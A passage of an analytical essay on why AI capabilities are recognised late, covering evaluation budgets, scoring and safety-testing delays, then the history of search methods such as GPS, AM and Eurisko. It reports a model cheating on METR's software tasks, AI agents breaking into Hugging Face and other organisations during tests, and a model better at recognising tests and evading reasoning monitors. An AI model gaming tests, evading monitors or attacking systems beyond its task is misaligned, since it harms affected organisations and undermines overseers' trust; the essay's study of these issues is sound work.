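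Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month, and the total is not a score for any one model. But Bloom had estimated in August that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre, so anyone who relied on the official score of two would have underestimated how soon the rest would start being solved.

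Requiring answers in a form that a program could check may also have hidden some ability. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the checkable version ran to 1.2 million lines. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a model might find a correct argument but fail to translate it into this form, and they think the scores may therefore substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

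The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect of token budgets more systematically in *More compute, more capability*, using an 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times in five. On a set of cybersecurity tasks, the best models had a horizon of about two hours with up to 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first.

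The token budget also affects how fast the field seems to be moving. AISI found that newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, and over a year of releases the trend in measured ability was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. A test with a small budget can therefore underestimate both current ability and its growth.

### Three answers from one test

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting a flaw in the test or using a method the task forbids. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

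| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | – |

A model that cheats on a task shows that it can find a shortcut, but not whether it could have done the task properly. Counting the attempt as a failure may therefore understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. When METR excluded such attempts, it had no data left on several of the longest and most informative tasks.

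METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged, based on the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement may well be right, but the test designed to measure this ability could not confirm or refute it.

### A hundred dollars and ten million

Noam Brown, who built Libratus and now works at OpenAI, thinks current safety tests are too cheap to detect the capabilities they test for. In slides from 2026, he writes that such tests typically cost less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million on inference. If performance depends on inference compute, passing the cheap test is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do with 100,000 times the money.

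AISI's figures make the $100 estimate plausible. In one set of security challenges, AISI put the average cost of a run at under $1 for the easier challenges and close to $100 for some of the hardest. A full evaluation costs more because it needs many tasks and repeats.

Brown proposes measuring performance at several budgets and projecting the curve to the amounts an attacker could afford. In the abstract of his conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he recommends changing developers' safety frameworks to account for this. He also sees expensive runs as a preview, because what costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year.

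There is some evidence that the cost is falling quickly. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports an internal OpenAI test of breaking into browser software, in which GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, succeeded in 50.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for the original GPT-6 Astra. Based on prices in the same report, Sol costs a fifth as much per token. Getting from $1 million to $100 would still take between five and six more reductions of that size, and the price per token is not the same as the price per successful attack.

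Projecting a curve far beyond the tested range is risky. In AISI's tests, 20 times as many tokens gave a horizon about seven times as long. If that rate held for a 100,000-fold increase, a two-hour horizon would grow to about 3,500 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, but no experiment supports such a figure. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. It lists predicting the results of large runs from small ones as an open question.

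*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a partial answer to a narrower version of the problem. It estimates how likely each of a set of prompts is to produce an unwanted response, then uses the highest of those probabilities to forecast rare responses that a small test would miss. This may help when the danger comes from a very large number of separate requests, but it is less obviously useful when one system works on a single problem for weeks. Brown says that the only way to be sure what a model will do after a month is to run it for a month.

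Researchers also disagree about whether newer models benefit more from extra tokens. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that newer models can usefully spend more tokens, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. It also estimates that a model trained with a tenth of another's compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to match it. Jones found a factor of about 15 in Hex. A rule based on training compute could therefore miss a model just below the threshold whose users are willing to pay for much more inference.

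Another objection is that a state with $10 million to spend could hire skilled people instead of using AI, so the important question is what the model adds to what those people could already do. Brown's argument shows that low-budget tests cannot reveal what a model would do on a large budget, but it does not show that every model is dangerous when given one.

Some critics think benchmarks already make models look too capable. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark tasks are unusually clear-cut because a program has to be able to mark them. He reports that the length of real work tasks models could handle at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. A small budget can understate what a model does on a test, and an easy test can overstate how useful it is at work, but these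 errors won't necessarily cancel out.

Brown's forecast shows how hard it can be to tell whether a capability threshold has been crossed. In the interview published by The Transcript Desk, he recalled saying in 2017 that he was over 90 per cent confident no AI would write a thought-provoking novel within ten years. He now thinks existing models could probably do it with enough scaffolding (extra software that organises their work), but he would want to see it done with very little scaffolding before calling it general intelligence. Neither the 2017 forecast nor the usual wording of a safety threshold specifies how much scaffolding is allowed.

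### When somebody looks

Even a good test reveals nothing until someone runs it and reads the results. Two incidents in 2026 are dated precisely enough to measure this delay.

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, four days after the disclosure and nine days after the attack began, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI, METR and another research group published detailed reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the break-in.

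Anthropic's case took longer. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that misconfigured evaluations had led to break-ins at three real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, three to four months after the first.

These delays were in noticing what models did, which is weaker evidence about unrecognised capability. A developer can know that a model is able to break into a computer and still not notice that it has done so. Both incidents happened during tests of this kind of ability.

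A change in the pace of research at Anthropic is a closer example of a capability that nobody had properly recognised. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. It gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to examine the claim.

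METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Its best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders therefore learned of the acceleration about 13 months after it began.

Some of that delay was unavoidable, because a line on a graph has to continue for a while before anyone can tell it has become steeper. Secrecy probably added to the delay, since three of the models on METR's graph were internal and better than any public model. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had hardly changed. He adds that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, so METR's finding should not have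 been a complete surprise.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has, based on the report and Anthropic's policy. But METR attributes only about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. If progress doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised a year's progress to 1.8 years' worth, slightly below the threshold as Rodriguez describes it. The uncertainty in METR's estimate is much larger than that shortfall. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

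Sometimes an ability goes unnoticed because nobody has tested for it. After OpenAI announced in August that Astra had solved ten open mathematics problems, people gave one of them to older models. According to a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable both proved the result in ordinary chat windows. Models already in use could therefore probably have solved at least one of the ten problems before the announcement. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Astra, because people who know that a problem has a solution have more reason to keep trying. Adamczewski and Bloom say that nobody knows when AI first became able to prove such results, because nobody had tested successive models on the same problems.

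Everyday users can notice sooner that a threshold has been crossed. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, a year after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, the programmer Willison (2026) called it a consequential model "with hindsight". But by his own account, he and others experimented with it and similar tools in December 2025 and were ready to use them for real work in January, about six weeks after the release. They learned what the model could do by trying it on problems they already had.

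Outside safety testers often have less time than that. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers were getting days with a new model instead of weeks, and that many shared one connection with a usage limit. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists the start of access on 26 October, first findings on 30 October and a final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

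In three weeks, SecureBio found that an early version with some safeguards switched off rarely refused certain dangerous requests, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. But three weeks is too short to observe how a system behaves over a month of continuous work.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

If tests can miss a capability, a developer can use precautionary classification, which means applying the stricter safeguards unless the developer can show that the model is still below the threshold.

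OpenAI grades cyber capability as High or, above that, Critical. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, its first launch at that level (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, February 2026). On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical. It classified Astra as Critical 25 days later, on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and began a limited release on 3 September.

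About seven months passed between the two levels, but the capability may have taken more or less time to develop. A precautionary date is when a developer stopped being confident that a model was below the threshold. Better tests could make that date earlier or later without any change in the model.

The case for acting early depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If missing a dangerous model would do 50 times as much harm as restricting a safe one, restriction is the better choice whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. Tests with small budgets and uncertain scoring can rarely bring the chance below that. A precautionary rule also gives developers a reason to test properly, because a weak test is no longer enough to clear a model for release.

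However, the restrictions also hinder legitimate security work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which came out on 17 November with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), are at the Critical level for cyber. Infobae reports that OpenAI tightened the models' default limits and acknowledged that this obstructs some legitimate research into software flaws. The new models are less useful than the original GPT-6 Astra even for security work that OpenAI permits, so defenders lose some of the benefit of the more capable model. In outside tests by the security firm Irregular, no model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

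GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released publicly at its High level for AI self-improvement. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising a test and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both tendencies make a reassuring result harder to trust. As they grow, developers will be able to rule out less, and "cannot rule out" could apply to almost every new model. The label would then not help anyone decide which models need the strictest safeguards.

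## Why recognition came late, and which methods were overrated instead

Six explanations cover most of the delays in recognising what search algorithms could do, though none fits every case. They are relevant to testers who worry about missing an ability, because specialists have missed abilities before.

### Six explanations, each with a test

A search method may have been recognised late because people tried it with too little computation. If so, the same program should become strong on a faster machine without any other change. This explanation fits full-width chess search, since slowing down a modern chess program lowers its rating by hundreds of points. It doesn't fit the plain satisfiability method of 1962, because Knuth's version of that method finished only four test problems on a 2019 computer.

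Worst-case theory may have discouraged people from trying these algorithms. If so, opinion should change soon after someone runs the experiment, as it did when Heller's simulations showed that a Viterbi decoder needed only 64 states. The explanation also fits evolution strategies, which one theoretical analysis had made look hopeless for large networks. It fits satisfiability less well, because Davis and his colleagues were disappointed with their program nine years before Cook proved his theorem, and researchers kept building solvers after he did.

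A third possibility is that "brute force" had a bad name. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how some AI researchers came to believe from about 1965 that the essence of intelligence lay in large amounts of specific knowledge, so search was getting less attention when the strong chess programs of the mid-1970s appeared. But if a bad name was the reason, specialists should have resisted brute force even after they saw good results, and most chess programmers had switched to it within seven years of Chess 4.0. Newell also recalls an opposite prejudice, against heuristics. Many engineers of the 1950s thought it odd, or even frivolous, to give a computer unproved rules of thumb when they could have analysed the problem properly.

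Contests may have rewarded things other than good search. Poker is the clear case, because the annual competition favoured ever larger precomputed strategies, and safe search lost to naive search when programs played each other. In Go, by contrast, tournaments made the strength of Monte Carlo tree search obvious within about a year.

Some methods may have been recognised late because they lacked a component. Go programs needed a rule for distributing playouts, satisfiability solvers needed clause learning, and evolution strategies needed large pretrained models. This explanation covers more cases than any other, partly because it is hard to refute, since anything added before a success can be called the missing part. A fair test is to run the new component on an old computer. Clause learning passes, since Knuth's clause-learning solver finished 31 problems on a 1999 computer. The explanation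 fails for the Viterbi algorithm, which was complete when Viterbi published it.

Finally, people in different fields may have known the same idea under different names. Operations researchers had methods like Viterbi's years before he did, and the most extreme "Sleeping Beauty" papers tend to gain recognition in another discipline. But Omura recognised Viterbi's method as dynamic programming in 1968 and still thought it impractical for long memories. Separate invention doesn't always cause delay either. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Newell and Simon, McCarthy, Samuel and Brudno all invented alpha-beta pruning independently, and chess programmers still used it.

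### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, known for his work on reinforcement learning, attributes most of this to researchers working as if the computation available to them were fixed (*The Bitter Lesson*, 2019). On that assumption, building in human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available over slightly more than the length of a typical research project. Search and learning, the two kinds of method that Sutton says can use the extra computation, then overtake methods that depend on built-in knowledge.

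He accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but thinks they do in practice. Researchers who spend time on one have less for the other, and they get attached to the approach they have invested in. Built-in knowledge also complicates a program, which can make it worse at using a bigger computer. So knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from the approach most people had neglected.

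Besides chess and Go, Sutton cites speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, some programs relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. The winning programs instead used hidden Markov models, the statistical models to which engineers apply the Viterbi algorithm, and did much more computation. In vision, researchers first wrote programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes, and neural networks later did better without being programmed to look for either.

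The history of chess and Go supports the outcome Sutton describes more than his account of how researchers reached it. He says that most computer-chess researchers pursued methods based on human understanding and were dismayed by Deep Blue's win. Yet most chess programmers had adopted full-width search long before that match, so much of the dismay probably came from AI researchers outside computer chess. He also says that the effort to put human knowledge into Go programs proved "irrelevant, or worse" once search worked at scale. But MoGo played better with built-in knowledge of promising moves, and AlphaGo learned from human games. Of the three Go programs, only AlphaGo Zero succeeded without either kind of human knowledge.

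Satisfiability fits his view poorly in another way. Clause learning is a general method, as he would want, but it helps by avoiding computation. This let it beat the plain method even when clause learning ran on a computer twenty years older.

Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that Sutton had overlooked where the human effort goes. People had designed the structure of convolutional neural networks, the best-known image-labelling programs, to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. People also choose each network's architecture and training routine, and put knowledge into the labels on the training images. Brooks thought networks still lacked some knowledge they needed. One trained for self-driving cars read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. A person wouldn't make this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed-limit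 signs are white, but a camera's pixels don't reveal an object's true colour in any simple way.

Brooks's other objections were about resources. A network might need a huge number of examples to learn what a person learns from a handful, only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, and computing power per chip was growing more slowly. He estimated that a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He wanted to judge a method by all the resources it used, including the ingenuity people put into it.

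I think these pieces disagree less than their titles suggest. Sutton himself says that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, so the disagreement is partly over how much built-in structure counts as knowledge. The cost objections are serious for anyone who has to pay, but they don't show that a method would fail if it were funded.

A commenter under Brooks's post recommends building in knowledge that rules out incorrect solutions but not correct ones. Alpha-beta pruning and the Viterbi decoder both do this, but the screening rules in early chess programs could also rule out correct moves.

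In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts that computation plus general methods "keeps winning". He asks which problems are enough like search and learning for that lesson to apply, and what people should do about the others if current AI runs into diminishing returns. He leaves both questions open.

There is a little systematic evidence. The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* describes a survey of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. The survey covers what vision researchers chose to do, but not how well the alternatives would have worked. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, which the article also cites, comes closer to testing that. It reports that general techniques for stabilising training did significantly better than improvements specific to reinforcement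 learning, across a variety of environments.

Sutton doesn't explain how to tell in advance which general methods will keep improving as computation grows. Newell and Simon had a very general search method in 1957, but it didn't keep improving with more computation.

### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw created the General Problem Solver (GPS) as a single program for many kinds of problem. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) presented it in December 1958. GPS used means–ends analysis, which compares the present situation with the goal, picks an important difference and looks for an action that reduces it. If that action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a new goal.

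The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this works. Three discs sit on peg A with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move them all to peg C, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

1. The largest disc is on A and should be on C, so the program wants to move it.
2. Two discs are on top of it. The new goal is to get both of them onto B.
3. The middle disc can't move while the smallest is on top of it, so the next goal is to move the smallest to C.
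4. The smallest disc is free. The program moves it and returns to the goals it had postponed.

Continuing like this solves the puzzle in seven moves, the fewest possible. The method contains nothing about discs or pegs, so in principle the same program could work on any problem stated in this form. But someone also had to specify which differences mattered and which actions reduced them. On problems much more complex than puzzles, the number of combinations grew too fast for the program to handle.

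Expectations were very high in 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes a speech that Simon wrote with Newell and gave that year. They said that they had the elements of a theory of problem-solving by rules of thumb, and that intuition, insight and learning were "no longer exclusive possessions of humans". They made four predictions for the next ten years.

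| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Programs had settled open questions by 1999, though people may disagree about which were important |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Depends on the critics |
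| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or "qualitative statements" | Hard to get wrong, since a theory in ordinary words could count as qualitative |

Simon warned his audience that examples of successful programs were "still very few". He mentioned one that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that found proofs in logic, and one that played a fairly good game of draughts. The forecast was therefore based on a handful of early results on small problems. *Conversable Economist* suggests that the most imaginative and expert people in a field may be so excited by its advances that they understate what is still difficult.

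Newell recalls that his and Simon's theorem prover, the Logic Theorist, was soon far outperformed by a program by Hao Wang, because Wang used results from mathematical logic while they had tried to capture how people look for proofs. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997), Newell increasingly turned his attention to the limitations and inflexibility of these early models.

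GPS did better as psychology. Ohlsson (2012) writes in *The Problems with Problem Solving* that Newell and Simon's approach dominated the study of problem-solving for more than three decades, before it stopped driving research in the early 1990s. Heuristic search, the broader idea behind GPS, also survived. Newell says that it kept turning up even in programs built around expert knowledge, except where the problems were very easy relative to the knowledge supplied.

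Newell and Simon overestimated one approach to computer chess and underestimated another. In 1957 they expected a computer chess champion thirty years too early, and in 1975 they doubted the prospects of brute-force search, which later produced one. Both times they favoured search that resembles human thought.

### AM and Eurisko

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, completed AM, a program that looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* describes how AM started with 250 rules of thumb and about a hundred incomplete descriptions of concepts from elementary set theory, such as the union of two sets. It kept a ranked list of small tasks with reasons for each, such as generalising prime numbers because they had proved useful. Lenat reported that in one hour AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the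 natural numbers, and theorems such as unique factorisation (every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way).

Haase, who had rebuilt parts of AM and its successor at MIT, explains in *Discovery Systems* (1987) how some of these ideas came about. One of AM's rules was to define a new concept whenever some, but not all, examples of one concept also belonged to another. Some ways of factorising a number consist of just two factors, and applying the rule to these led AM to the primes, such as 7, which can only be factorised as 1 × 7. Another rule restricted an operation to an interesting special case. Restricting addition to primes led AM to Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

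Haase recalls that AM "seemed to bring the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep". But AM stopped making new discoveries, and no programs with superhuman mathematical ability followed. Lenat first concluded that AM had failed because it couldn't invent rules of thumb for the subjects it opened up. He started work on Eurisko, which would treat rules of thumb as another subject to explore, and found this much harder than he expected.

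The difficulty led Lenat to reconsider why AM had worked. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, his 1984 analysis with John Seely Brown, emphasises how AM represented its ideas. *EURISKO* gives the same explanation in more detail. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short program in Lisp and made new concepts by changing the code. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that small changes to a useful concept often produced another useful one.

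For example, a Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal by checking that either both are empty, or their first items match and the rest of the lists are equal. Deleting the requirement that the first items match leaves a program that tests only whether the lists have the same length.

AM derived numbers from size by replacing every item in a list with the same symbol, T. A list of three apples and a list of three pears both become T T T, and lists of this kind behave like whole numbers. Haase points out that Lenat named them "Numbers". The program had only defined a special kind of list. The rule that produced them worked only once, because its results had too little structure for it to work on again.

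Rules of thumb have no such relationship with Lisp. When Lenat made the same kinds of change to them, the results were almost always useless, and often worse than useless. So he designed a language that split each rule into dozens of labelled entries for its conditions, actions and other properties. Small changes then usually made sense, and he reported results in eight areas, from number theory to the design of three-dimensional chips.

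Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of warships. The journalist George Johnson reports that Eurisko "easily won" the 1981 tournament with a fleet based on principles it had discovered itself, "with some help" from Lenat. Lenat says that letting the program change its own control code, however, always led to bugs.

Lisp happened to suit mathematics, but for Eurisko Lenat had to make the language fit the subject himself. Brooks's objection to Sutton applies here too, since a person had done part of the work before the search began. It is hard to say how much the search contributed.

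In 1987, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum gave a third explanation, writing that the programs were limited by their lack of everyday knowledge rather than by computing time, as the two had expected. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (1987) then complained in *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list, that nobody had rigorously tested any of the three explanations, so more than ten years later people still didn't understand why AM worked.

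Dietterich guessed that AM's ways of making concepts generated a space so full of interesting ones that almost any search would have found some. If so, a program without rules of thumb would have been slower, but not hopelessly slow. He cited a student, Weimin Shen, whose program tried combinations of operations by brute force and rediscovered addition, multiplication, division, logarithms and many more of AM's concepts without altering any Lisp code. Gan and Isola later explained the success of evolution strategies similarly, arguing that good solutions are common near the weights of a large pretrained model.

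If Dietterich was right, people had credited the wrong part of the program. He called AM a success because its behaviour was new and interesting, but "a methodological failure" because nobody had done the follow-up experiments.

### Tree search at DeepSeek

After AlphaGo Zero, an obvious next step was to train a language model the same way, with a tree search finding better answers and the model learning from them. DeepSeek tried this while developing its reasoning model R1, and the January 2025 paper on R1 lists Monte Carlo tree search among the unsuccessful attempts.

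The researchers had the model divide its answers into steps, so that the search could explore different continuations of each step. A second network, the value model, estimated how promising each partial answer was. They planned to train both networks on the answers the search found and then repeat the process, as AlphaGo Zero had done with its games.

DeepSeek gave two reasons for the failure. First, a Go position allows a few hundred moves at most, whereas a language model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from at every step. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could add at each point, but the model could then get stuck with a mediocre approach. Second, the value model was hard to train. In Go, the rules determine who has won, and the network can learn from millions of finished games what a promising position looks like. It is much harder to judge whether half an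 argument is promising, and a poor value model misdirects every step of the search.

R1 instead learned from complete answers that a program could check, which avoids judging partial ones. DeepSeek's researchers reported that tree search could still improve answers at inference when paired with a value model trained beforehand, but the cycle of repeated improvement didn't work. They also warned that their failures didn't prove such methods couldn't produce a good reasoning model. This was one company's attempt with one design, and many other designs remain untried.

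### The failures nobody remembers

People wrote about the failures of GPS, AM and DeepSeek's tree search, which is unusual. Haase remarks that AI researchers usually set a project aside after "a brief moment in the limelight with a handful of examples". According to Newell, once it is clear which ideas have won, a historian can trace their ancestors and add "a few dead-ending branches".

Suppose that 1,000 search methods look unpromising at first and 20 of them eventually succeed. Historians write about those 20 and about five famous failures. Someone who reads all 25 accounts will conclude that 80 per cent of unpromising methods come good in the end, when the true figure is 2 per cent. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

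The same bias affects the six explanations. Many methods that succeeded late had too little computation at first, but GPS and AM also ran on computers that would now seem very small. A shortage of computation helps to explain late success only if it was less common among the methods that never succeeded. The explanation that a component was missing has the same problem, because any method that failed can be said to have lacked whatever would have made it work.

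Comparing underrated methods with overrated ones doesn't remove the selection bias, because people remember both for being surprising. Simon's chess forecast, for example, is famous because it was wrong. It would be better to collect forecasts before knowing how they turned out. The 1984 panel on computer chess is a very small sample of this kind. Its members had the same evidence and made mistakes in both directions.

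Citation studies can find papers that became important decades after publication, but they can't distinguish a good paper that is still unrecognised from a bad one. Judgements about which methods are overrated can also change. According to Newell, the organisers of the main international AI conference had decided by 1971 to stop accepting papers on pure pattern recognition. He names the Perceptron, an early neural network, as the typical work in that field. A list of overrated methods drawn up that year might well have included neural networks.

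### What someone could have seen at the time

Designers' attitudes don't help identify underrated methods, because a method counts as underrated only if people expected little of it. The designers of underrated and overrated methods did seem to differ in attitude. Viterbi thought his algorithm suboptimal and Brügmann said that his might sound ridiculous, while Simon and Newell announced machines that think.

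Evidence from early experiments is more promising. The table compares Lenat's two programs with two methods that later did well, using information available at the time or soon after.

| Method | Did more computation help? | Who or what judged the results? | Did it work on other problems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viterbi algorithm, 1969 | Yes, by allowing more states | Error rates in simulations | Yes, on Forney's modem |
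| Random playouts in Go, 2003 | Very little beyond 10,000 per decision | Matches, which it lost to GNU Go | Yes, in Othello |
| AM, 1976 | Probably not | Mostly Lenat | Not without a new representation |
| Eurisko, 1981–83 | Probably not | A tournament, which it won | Yes, after Lenat designed a new language |

The Viterbi algorithm does well on all three questions and AM does badly. Random playouts and Eurisko are misleading cases. Random playouts looked like a dead end only three years before Coulom combined them with a growing tree. Eurisko had beaten human players in open competition, so anyone who relied on results alone would have backed it.

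A better guide is how much a person has to supply for each new problem. Playouts need only the rules of the game, and the Viterbi algorithm needs only a set of states and a score for each step. GPS users had to work out the important differences, and Lenat had to find a language that suited the subject. DeepSeek needed a value model that it couldn't train well enough. A method that needs little can spread quickly if it becomes strong, as Monte Carlo tree search did, but needing little doesn't mean it will become strong. Evolution strategies need only a score, yet for decades nobody could train a large network with them.

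It also helps to know exactly why a method failed. DeepSeek named two obstacles, so other researchers can try again when they have a better way to judge partial answers or to limit the choices at each step. After AM, Lenat gave three different reasons in eleven years, and each would have sent a successor to work on a different problem.
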